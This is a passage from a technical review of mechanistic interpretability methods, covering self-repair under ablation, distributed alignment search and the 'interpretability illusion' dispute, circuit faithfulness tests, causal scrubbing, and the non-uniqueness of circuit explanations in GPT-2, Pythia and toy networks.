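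After fitting each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues tested it at doses of ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range, and the lines explained between 65 and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it follows a straight line, because the test for the 68 units checked only that the slope wasn't zero. They acknowledge that a curve through the same three points predicted the new doses better. For one strongly responding neuron in Gemma 2 9B, the fitted line gives a contribution of −1.06 on true statements in the clean run, but the measured value is −1.42. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off.

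They also applied the method to the indirect object circuit, giving doses to name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ten of the circuit's heads could respond because they are in later layers. Seven of them had reliable, roughly linear responses, all with negative slopes: five backup name movers, name mover 10.0 and negative name mover 10.7. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two of the other three heads hardly responded. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly linear when the researchers also controlled head 10.7.

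Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, one in each of three models. This doesn't contradict the 30% estimate, which is a share of the ablated head's direct effect and comes from ablations that usually reduce the norm of the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues' doses replace one task signal with another, which need not reduce the norm. They say their check does not apply to deletions.

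### Where the two accounts differ

The accounts give the same explanation of anti-erasure. A neuron that adds −0.7x when an earlier head adds x partly cancels the head's output, and its contribution shrinks automatically when the head's does. The accounts differ on whether the remaining self-repair works in the same way.

Compensation may instead work like a switch. In a simple model by McGrath and colleagues, a later component adds nothing while the earlier one has its normal value, and otherwise supplies the missing amount. A single ablation can't distinguish this from a fixed slope. If a unit contributes 0 in the clean run and 0.5 at a dose of −1, a fixed slope predicts 0.25 at the midpoint, while a switch that turns on only beyond the midpoint predicts 0. Testing closely spaced doses, especially near the clean value, would distinguish the two.

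The results at intermediate doses are evidence against abrupt switches in most of the units that Ahmad and colleagues selected, though the researchers acknowledge that other units might be inactive until an ablation. Their main evidence also comes from one true/false task and from units chosen for their vocabulary. Given these limits and the separate role of rescaling in deletions, it is too early to settle on a single explanation for all self-repair.

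"Counterweight" is also an awkward name for the backup name movers, because it suggests that they initially opposed the right name. In Gong's experiment, these heads together already favoured the right name before the ablation and favoured it more afterwards, a change that a negative slope can also describe.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the compensation comes from reduced opposition. They ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to copying the right name. Changes later in the network restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the name suppressing it less, 0.51 from the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and about 0.14 from rescaling. The 0.51 could include both backups and counterweights, and only varying the dose would show how those components respond.

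If the dose account is right, much of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found across prompts arises because the same ablation delivers a different dose to each one. Calculating those doses should therefore explain much of the noise. Someone would first have to construct partner prompts, because ordinary text has no natural ones.

### How to check for compensation

When a component has a small ablation effect, the experimenter should ablate it together with the components suspected of compensating, and compare the damage with the sum of the separate effects. Removing more components usually does more damage, so the test needs a control that removes the same number of other components. Gong and colleagues also compared the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage. Removing those sets did not expose the backup heads. The AUROC for identifying them was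 0.40, compared with about 0.94 after removing the name movers. The experimenter can then hold the suspected compensators at their clean outputs to measure how much of the score depends on their response to the ablation. This test also needs a control, because holding eight random heads fixed lowered the score by 0.27 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

To vary the dose, researchers need a few more runs, in which they set the activation to several values between those it takes on the two prompts. It also helps to calculate the doses an ordinary ablation delivers, because the same ablation can be a much more extreme test of one name mover head than of another. Mean ablation gives heads 9.6 and 9.9 a median dose close to zero, but the dose falls outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs for 9.6, compared with 8% for 9.9.

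Results should report both direct and total effects, measured with the LayerNorm divisor free and with it frozen, and should give the spread across prompts as well as the average. A large direct effect with a small total effect is a sign of compensation, while the reverse suggests that the component acts through others.

Reporting both effects matters particularly when comparing models. Gupta and colleagues estimated how the final logit difference changes when ablations remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution from models of different sizes. In Pythia-410M, compensation was strong enough to leave the difference about 0.05 above its clean value, while in Pythia-12B it fell by about 0.38.

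## Patching directions found by training

Patching a whole head or MLP block works best when the network keeps each piece of information in a component of its own. But a piece of information may lie across many neurons that also carry other things. Researchers can then patch along a direction, which changes one weighted combination of the neurons and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. If v is a direction of length one, h_A the activation on the prompt they copy from and h_B the activation on the prompt they copy into, the patched activation is

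h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

The same method works with several perpendicular directions at once, which together make up a subspace.

### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which finds v by training. DAS starts from a guess at the algorithm the network uses. For indirect objects, the guess might be that the network first works out whether the repeated name came first or second, and then outputs the other name.

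In the prompt "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the repeated name, "John", comes second in the opening pair. In a partner prompt that begins "Then, John and Mary", it comes first. If a patch from the partner replaced only this position information, the algorithm would output the second name in the original prompt, "John", which is wrong. DAS searches for the direction whose patching most reliably produces these predicted outputs.

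In the general version, a rotation R re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, and a matrix D picks out the few coordinates assigned to the algorithm's variable. The patched activation is

h_B′ = R⁻¹((I − D)R h_B + D R h_A)

where I is the identity matrix. Training adjusts R by gradient descent to raise the probability of the predicted output, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The experimenter normally chooses the number of coordinates in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this too, by giving each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 for how much to copy.

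The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network. In practice, experimenters test only a sample of interventions.

Even a perfect score may not show what the network represents. The paper that introduced DAS found perfect matches for two variables: whether two items are equal and whether one word entails another. The representation of entailment consisted of smaller representations of which words were present, while the representation of equality did not break down into smaller parts like these.

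### An illusion in three numbers

A direction scores well in training if patching it changes the output as predicted, however it does so. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead, using a tiny network. Up to the order of the entries, the network turns an input x into the hidden state (x, x, 0) and outputs the first entry plus twice the third, so the output is always x. The second entry doesn't affect the output, and the third is zero for every input.

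Suppose an experimenter runs the network on x = 1 and patches in values from x = 5.

| Patch along | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First entry, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 1, 0) | 5 |
| Second entry, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 5, 0) | 1 |
| Third entry, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Second and third together, (0, 1, 1)/√2 | (1, 3, 2) | 5 |

For any pair of inputs, the last patch changes the output exactly as replacing x would, although patching either of its two entries alone has no effect. In this example, the second entry differs between the inputs by 4. Patching along the diagonal adds half of this difference to each entry, so the third entry rises from 0 to 2, which adds 4 to the output.

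Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if changing it never affects the output, like the second entry here. They call a direction dormant if it hardly varies on ordinary inputs but would affect the output if it varied more, like the third entry. An illusory direction combines the two. Patching along it produces an off-distribution state in which the dormant entry affects the output through a pathway that ordinary inputs hardly use.

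### Indirect objects and stored facts

MLP blocks have many disconnected directions. A block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix converts their activations into the 768 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. The activations can therefore change along at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting anything later. Any direction among the neurons splits into a disconnected part, which the matrix turns into zero, and a part at right angles to it, which affects the block's output.

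Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for directions in the last token's activations that encode the position of the repeated name. They trained one direction among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP block and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Both places lie between the S-inhibition heads, which supply this information, and the name movers, which use it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for the MLP block.

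The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100% means the wrong name ended up with the higher logit. Accuracy is the share of patches after which the wrong name was the model's top prediction.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
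| Its read part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Its unread part | 0 | 0.0 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Trained residual direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its read part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Its unread part | 13.9 | 0.4 |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Removing the unread part of that direction, which cannot influence the output by itself, eliminated most of this effect. On ordinary prompts, the unread part also distinguished the two name orders much more clearly than the read part, as the explanation predicts.

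The trained direction in the residual stream did well in this test, where "read" meant used by the name movers to calculate where to attend. Makelov and colleagues also derived a direction without DAS, by calculating which change to the stream would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the trained direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

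They then replaced the MLP block's weights with random ones and trained a direction among the resulting activations. Adding this patch's effect to the real block's output reduced the logit difference more than patching the original direction had. This is strong evidence that the MLP result did not depend on anything the block had learned. A 100-dimensional subspace of the real block removed 62% of the logit difference and appeared to work in the same way, so the problem was not limited to single directions.

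In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained directions to change recalled facts, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" continued with "Rome" instead of "Paris". Patching along these directions often worked, but patching only the read part did not. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect on the logit difference between the two answers.

The result also matters for fact editing. The ROME method changes a fact with a small edit to one MLP block's output matrix. Earlier researchers had found that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in layers 20 to 35, an intervention along one direction closely approximates a ROME edit. When they used only the direction's read part, the intervention almost completely failed. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

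### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion" for these directions. They argue that the directions reflect how the network really represents information, and that a good method should find them.

One of their objections is that the test for an illusion can reject a direction that everyone considers genuine. In the three-number network, the output depends only on the combination (1, 0, 2), so the read part of the first-entry direction is (0.2, 0, 0.4). Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

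The calculation is right, but it leaves the read part at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length one in their experiments. Rescaling restores the genuine direction's full effect and gives an output of 5, although Wu and colleagues think it would make that direction look even worse. The misleading direction's read part also gives 5 after rescaling, because a network with a single output number reads only one direction. The tiny network is therefore too simple for this test to separate the two cases. Wu and colleagues are still right that a genuine direction can have an unread part, since ordinary inputs vary the activations in unread directions too.

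They also consider an accuracy of 4.2% a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these prompts right. In Alpaca, a larger language model, they had reached about 85% on a different task. They point out that a patch can remove a large share of the logit difference without changing any answer. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half of a tiny logit difference.

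GPT-2 small is usually much more confident than that. Its average logit difference on these prompts was about 3.3, so a 46.7% reduction would typically be about 1.5 logits. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is substantial for one component, because several heads normally supply the position information together. Wu and colleagues' own results support this and show that a component can contribute even when accuracy is near zero. When they trained a direction in each layer 8 head separately, accuracy was 0% every time, even for head 8.6, which has the largest noising effect of any head in the network.

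Their criticism of the fact experiments is more persuasive. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a test can support only the algorithm "give the other prompt's answer", and a direction fitted to one pair is unlikely to work on others. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The conference version reports that the effect seems strongest when training overfits a small dataset. Overfitting doesn't explain the indirect object result, though, because Makelov and colleagues tested that direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

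The remaining disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. Wu and colleagues hold that an algorithm explains a network to the extent that it predicts what the network does under the chosen interventions, which commits them to accepting several explanations of the same network. In the three-number example, one explanation is that the first entry carries x to the output. Another is that the diagonal direction carries x, while the remaining contributions, x and −x, cancel out. Both give the right output, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between them is artificial in such a small network.

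In a real transformer, they want an explanation to describe the route by which the network normally produces its answer. They therefore have to treat heads and MLP blocks as meaningful units, since the distinction between this route and others becomes much weaker if an experimenter can freely mix activations from different components. They also have to judge what is plausible. The MLP block could contain two strong signals about name position that always cancel, but they think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. They admit that they have no definition of the true explanation.

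Wu and colleagues' standard may be enough for someone who only wants to control the output. But the stricter standard seems right for a claim that GPT-2 small gets information about which name came first from its layer 8 MLP block, because the looser standard would support the same claim about a block with random weights.

### Aligning almost any network with almost any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, so it assumes that information lies along straight directions. Some information may not. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation becomes an arbitrary invertible function, which may bend and fold the space of activations. They proved that a perfect match between algorithm and network then always exists, as long as five assumptions hold:

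1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
3. In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already gives the right answer on every input.

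The match holds for interventions whose values come from running real inputs. The proof works because the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough function can compute the algorithm's variable from them and store it in one coordinate. After the swap, the inverse function can map the result to an activation that makes the network output what the algorithm predicts. Much of the computation may therefore happen in the function rather than in the network. With no swap, the function and its inverse cancel and leave the network's ordinary answer, so the proof needs the fifth assumption.

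Because of that assumption, the theorem doesn't cover networks that can't do the task, but the experiments included some. Sutter and colleagues used a reversible neural network as the function and tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on identifying indirect objects. The alignment was perfectly accurate for randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, but they could still be aligned with the algorithm after training, though less accurately.

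Using nonlinear functions can also remove evidence about where a network performs a computation. On a task about whether pairs of items are equal, rotations matched the algorithm much less well in a small network's third layer than in earlier ones. With a nonlinear function, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers. The match for one other algorithm stayed around 50% with every kind of function, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a function that was too small. Training may therefore fail to find a perfect match even when one exists.

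Restricting the function to rotations makes the test somewhat informative again. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer nonlinear function matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. With rotations, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance. This suggests rotations are the better choice, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. Accuracy with rotations was sometimes higher than the model's own, so the rotations may also learn part of the task.

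Researchers faced the same problem with powerful probes and can respond in similar ways, such as by reporting how accuracy changes with the complexity of the function. They can also require the function to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear function had low accuracy. Such restrictions rule out some explanations but don't necessarily leave only one. More generally, Joshi and colleagues point out that evidence can narrow the explanations only to a set that the available interventions cannot distinguish.

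### Checking a trained direction

Restricting the search to rotations doesn't prevent the illusion that Makelov and colleagues found, since their misleading direction was a straight line. The simplest check for it is to patch the full component as well. If patching the full component has little effect but patching one direction inside it has a large effect, the direction may be activating a dormant pathway. Real signals that cancel each other out would give the same pattern, so the comparison can suggest an illusion but can't prove one. A trained direction can also do somewhat better than the full component without being illusory, as the one in the residual stream did.

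The experimenter should then split the direction into the part that later components read and the part they don't, rescale each to length one and patch them separately. A genuine direction should keep most of its effect when only the read part remains. The split is straightforward inside an MLP block, where the output matrix determines what later components can read. In the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the later heads together read every direction, so the experimenter has to decide which heads matter for the task. Makelov and colleagues could choose the name mover heads because Wang and colleagues had already identified the circuit. Makelov and colleagues still recommend searching in the residual stream, because all information at a token position passes through it and no earlier component can bypass the patch.

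Finally, the direction needs testing on inputs whose names and sentence templates do not appear in the training set, which a random split would not ensure. This catches directions that fit only one pair of facts and nonlinear functions that memorise names. It did not catch the misleading MLP direction, which removed 46.7% of the logit difference on a test set of this kind.

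## Testing whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour

The claim that a circuit of 26 heads identifies the indirect object in GPT-2 small implies that these heads are sufficient together, that the network relies on no others, and that each of the 26 matters. Testing heads one at a time can't establish this, because heads interact and can compensate for one another when ablated. Researchers therefore ablate everything outside the circuit and check how much of the behaviour remains.

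### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the full network, C the circuit and F the average logit difference over many prompts. F(C) is this average after ablating every head outside C, and C∖K is the circuit with a further set of heads, K, also ablated.

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

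minimality score of head v = |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

A circuit is faithful if the gap between its performance and the full network's is small. It is complete if this gap, called the incompleteness, stays small after ablating any set K of the circuit's heads in both the circuit and the network. It is minimal if every head has a large minimality score for at least one set K of the circuit's other heads, meaning that ablating the head along with K changes the circuit's performance much more than ablating K alone.

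Suppose a main head adds 3 to the logit difference. A backup head adds nothing while the main head is intact, but adds 2.5 once the main head is ablated. No other head affects the logit difference.

| Heads ablated (K) | Full network | Circuit with the main head only | Circuit with both heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Main head | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Backup head | 3 | Not in the circuit | 3 |
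| Both | 0 | Not in the circuit | 0 |

A circuit containing only the main head is perfectly faithful, but its incompleteness is 2.5 because the full network can still perform the task without the main head, while the circuit can't. Adding the backup makes the circuit complete. Ablating the backup alone changes nothing, but it passes the minimality test because its score is 2.5 when the main head has already been removed.

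On the indirect object task, the full network had a logit difference of 3.56. The 26-head circuit scored 0.46 lower, keeping 87% of that difference. Wang and colleagues compared it with a simpler circuit of 13 heads that left out the backup and negative name movers. The simpler circuit scored within 0.1 of the full network, so it was the more faithful of the two. But when they ablated random sets of heads or whole groups, the simpler circuit's score fell much further than the full network's, while the 26-head circuit's score stayed close to the network's.

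They then built up K one head at a time to make the incompleteness as large as possible. The larger circuit failed this test too, with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, about as much as its entire score, so the published circuit is incomplete by the researchers' own standard. It did better on minimality. For each head, they found a K for which the head changed the score by at least 1% of the network's original logit difference. This test is easy to pass, since they could choose a different K for each head.

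All of these tests leave the MLP blocks running normally. Ablating every MLP block except the first stops GPT-2 small from doing the task, so the 26 heads are not sufficient by themselves.

### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the other heads. They used mean ablation, averaging over prompts with three unrelated names, and kept each head only at the token positions where it has a role in the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders varied these choices in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024).

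A test can ablate either nodes, which are whole components, or edges, which are the connections between them. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one later component receives. The published circuit specifies edges, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating nodes, so the circuit's heads could still communicate through connections outside the circuit.

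| Change to the original test | Effect on the score of the indirect object circuit |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when the test respects the circuit's token positions |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only for nodes |
| Ablate at every token position instead of following the circuit's positions | Lower |
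| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the right name second | Higher than with prompts that mention it first |

A score over 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full network does, so it also fails to reproduce the network's behaviour. Miller and colleagues find this concerning because it happens in the test that best matches the original hypothesis.

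Name order affects other circuits too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic search to find a circuit in GPT-2 for each of four kinds of indirect object prompt. All four circuits scored higher when the right name came second, by 0.32 to 0.45.

The percentage of the network's performance that a circuit recovers also depends on whether it is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated the percentage. Suppose the full network scores 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 0.5. Their method gives 3.5/4.1, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. On the real prompts, Miller and colleagues found that a few percentages reached the tens of thousands. Even for the middle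 half of the prompts, the percentages spanned up to 50 points, so a circuit can match the network on average without matching it on many individual prompts.

Other published circuits were just as sensitive. One, in a four-layer model, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's description (its docstring). Its score was low when the test kept its heads only at the specified token positions, which suggests that the heads also matter at other positions. Another circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Under resample ablation it got 0% of the answers right, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the corrupted prompts always supplied information about a different sport. It did far better under mean ablation. The researchers who described this circuit were only trying to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the low score doesn't refute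 them.

Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit for a task is undefined until someone chooses an ablation. Their clearest evidence comes from a tiny network compiled from a program that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation preserves this information, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation, which destroys the information. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods based on resample ablation against the circuit needed under zero ablation, and none matched it perfectly. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and tested all three against the circuit needed under resample ablation. All three then found the circuit perfectly.

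For indirect objects, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if that mechanism can be assumed. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation produced it, and scores from different papers may not be comparable.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A score of 87% should also be compared with the scores of random circuits, since a large enough set of random connections might do equally well. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reached a chosen size. They tested whether a published circuit's score was closer to the full network's than the scores of at least 90% of random circuits. To pass this test at a 5% significance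 level with a sample of 100 random circuits, the published circuit has to be closer than at least 96 of them.

The circuits for indirect objects and for the greater-than task passed the test even when compared with random circuits that had 90% as many connections as the full network. The docstring circuit and an induction circuit, which continues repeated text in a two-layer model, passed when the random circuits had 30% as many. This is good evidence that researchers found something real in all four cases.

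Shi and colleagues also designed stricter tests of what an ideal circuit would do:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should each score higher on about half of the inputs. The test allows the circuit's share to be between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: after corrupting the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full network's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection should change the score more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant connection, they added a random path to the circuit and removed part of it again.

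| Circuit | Inputs on which it beat the full network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Two circuits in compiled networks, where the right answer is known, passed all three tests. The docstring result is unclear. The paper's main table lists that circuit as minimal, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's connections differed significantly from the irrelevant ones. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect object circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

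The equivalence test measures how often a circuit scores higher than the full model, but not by how much. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every input therefore fails, while one that scores far above it on half of the inputs and far below it on the rest passes. A circuit passes the independence test if the data show no clear relationship, but a small dataset may not reveal a relationship that exists. The induction data contained only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss a real failure. The induction circuit's pass is therefore weaker evidence than the other circuits' failures.

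On the indirect object identification task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that corrupting every head harmed performance less than corrupting only the circuit's heads. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern on both that task and the greater-than task when they corrupted the whole network, but not when they used zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it, especially when the replacement values come from corrupted prompts.

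### Causal scrubbing

Faithfulness tests show which components a behaviour needs, but not what those components do. Swapping the labels "name mover" and "induction head" would not change the circuit's score. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that tests the labels too. The method turns an explanation into a list of activations that should be interchangeable, swaps them all at once, and measures how much performance remains.

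Suppose that a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines their answers. A fourth component, C, also feeds into D but supposedly doesn't matter. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). The right answer is yes.
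2. For D, draw another input with the same answer, such as (2, 7, 1). According to the hypothesis, D's activation on this input should do just as well.
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (2, 7, 1) on whether the first number is greater than 3. It isn't, so (0, 9, 4) would do. For B, draw one that agrees on the second number, such as (8, 5, 3).
4. Give A and B random values for the numbers they supposedly ignore, and take C's activation from a completely random input.
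5. Run D on the resulting mixture, calculate the loss (the network's error) against the right answer for the reference input, and repeat for many reference inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, D still receives one no and one yes, and the answer is still yes. If A really depends on the third number, or if C matters, the swaps will usually damage the output. The researchers express the result as

performance recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

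where the random loss comes from shuffling the right answers among the inputs.

Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The hypothesis was that three particular heads pass information to the output. A version that also specified how two of them obtain their information recovered 88% of performance. Specifying this for only the third head gave 84%, and specifying it for all three gave 72%. A more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps and so has more chances to fail, which means a lower score doesn't necessarily make it a worse explanation.

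The method also showed that a popular account of induction heads was incomplete. In the simple version of that account, an induction head looks for earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what came next. This version recovered only 35% in a two-layer model. The score rose to 86% after the researchers let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and added more routes for information.

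It is hard to say how high a causal scrubbing score should be. Buck Shlegeris, who co-authored the method, later commented that he didn't know what results such as 20% or 50% meant. They could come from an explanation that is basically wrong or from one that lacks several minor factors. He also described the results on the indirect object task as mediocre and said that causal scrubbing had helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability. A reply in the same discussion reported better results for small networks, including one that does modular arithmetic. Shlegeris now prefers to judge methods by whether they help with a practical task.

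### What passing leaves open

A high score shows that, on the data used, the network performs about as well on average without the information that is irrelevant under the hypothesis. A false hypothesis can also get a high score. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives the example of a network that should add four numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1. The network adds all four correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that it ignores the last number.

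Causal scrubbing then replaces the last number at random. In half of the cases the new number is the same, and the error stays at 2. In a quarter of them, 1 becomes −1, which cancels the network's mistake and makes the error 0. In the remaining quarter, −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4. The average is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2

so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of performance. Checking individual inputs would reveal the problem immediately. Such cancellation is more likely when the network performs badly, because the swaps then have more room to improve some answers.

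Even when researchers look at individual inputs, causal scrubbing can't show which of two properties a component detects if the two always occur together in the data. Redwood Research also warns about heads that suppress an answer, as the negative name movers do. Leaving them out of a hypothesis can exaggerate how much the other heads contribute, so that the hypothesis appears to explain all of the network's performance.

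The conclusion a test supports also depends on how detailed the hypothesis is. A hypothesis that a group of components sorts a list will pass the test no matter which sorting method the network uses. The test supports a claim about the method only if the hypothesis assigns the method's intermediate steps to particular components.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues make this a general requirement in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (ICML 2025), proposing axioms under which researchers must test each step of an explanation as well as its final output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* uses a similar condition, called consistency. The researcher first specifies how to translate activations into the explanation's terms, for example by reading a neuron's value as yes or no. Translating the activations and then calculating the explanation's next step must give the same result as letting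 the network calculate its next step and then translating. In the addition example, this test would catch the false hypothesis because the network's running total changes with the last number, which the hypothesis rules out.

### Whether only one circuit can pass

An explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

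They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they listed every assignment of logic gates to its neurons that met the consistency condition, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and used patching to look for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

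The 85 circuits are the least surprising part of this result, because they only had to give the right output. They were not tested for completeness or minimality, so some may omit routes that the network uses and others may include unnecessary connections. The many readings and matches are harder to dismiss because they passed tests of the intermediate steps.

The problem was worse in larger networks. Among networks with at least one circuit reading, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

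All of these networks are far simpler than a language model, and an XOR network has only four basic inputs on which explanations could differ. A language model handles much more varied inputs, which may rule out many alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their result may not carry over to larger models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should have to show why. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) still lists the problem as unsolved. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve it, since simplicity did not single out one explanation in these experiments.

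One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique, which is close to Wu and colleagues' position on trained directions. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can likewise use any explanation that works, but should test it on the inputs they will use it for, because two circuits that agree on every test prompt can disagree on others.

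## Testing whether a component is specific to a task

A circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal on one task and still reveal little about how the network does that task, because almost everything else the network does may depend on the same components. Researchers test specificity by repeating the ablation on other tasks.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether components were specific to a task in a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was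 needed for only one or two of the games, and some were needed for just one.

Jonas and Kording say it is "grossly misleading" to call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because Donkey Kong is the only one of the three tested games that needs it. The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, and a game that nobody tested may need the same transistor. The experiment correctly measured what happened to the three games, but it didn't show what the transistor does.

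They blame this partly on the choice of tasks. Starting a game uses many functions at once, so a failure to start could have many causes. They suggest the removals might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. This is a reason to prefer narrow tasks, although even identifying an indirect object involves detecting a repeated name and copying another.

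### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they infer what a brain region does from the effects of injuries. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes their standard comparison, the double dissociation, in which one injury impairs one ability but not another, and a second injury does the reverse. In the classic example, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

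Researchers can make the same comparison with circuits. In this invented example, the numbers are percentage points of accuracy lost.

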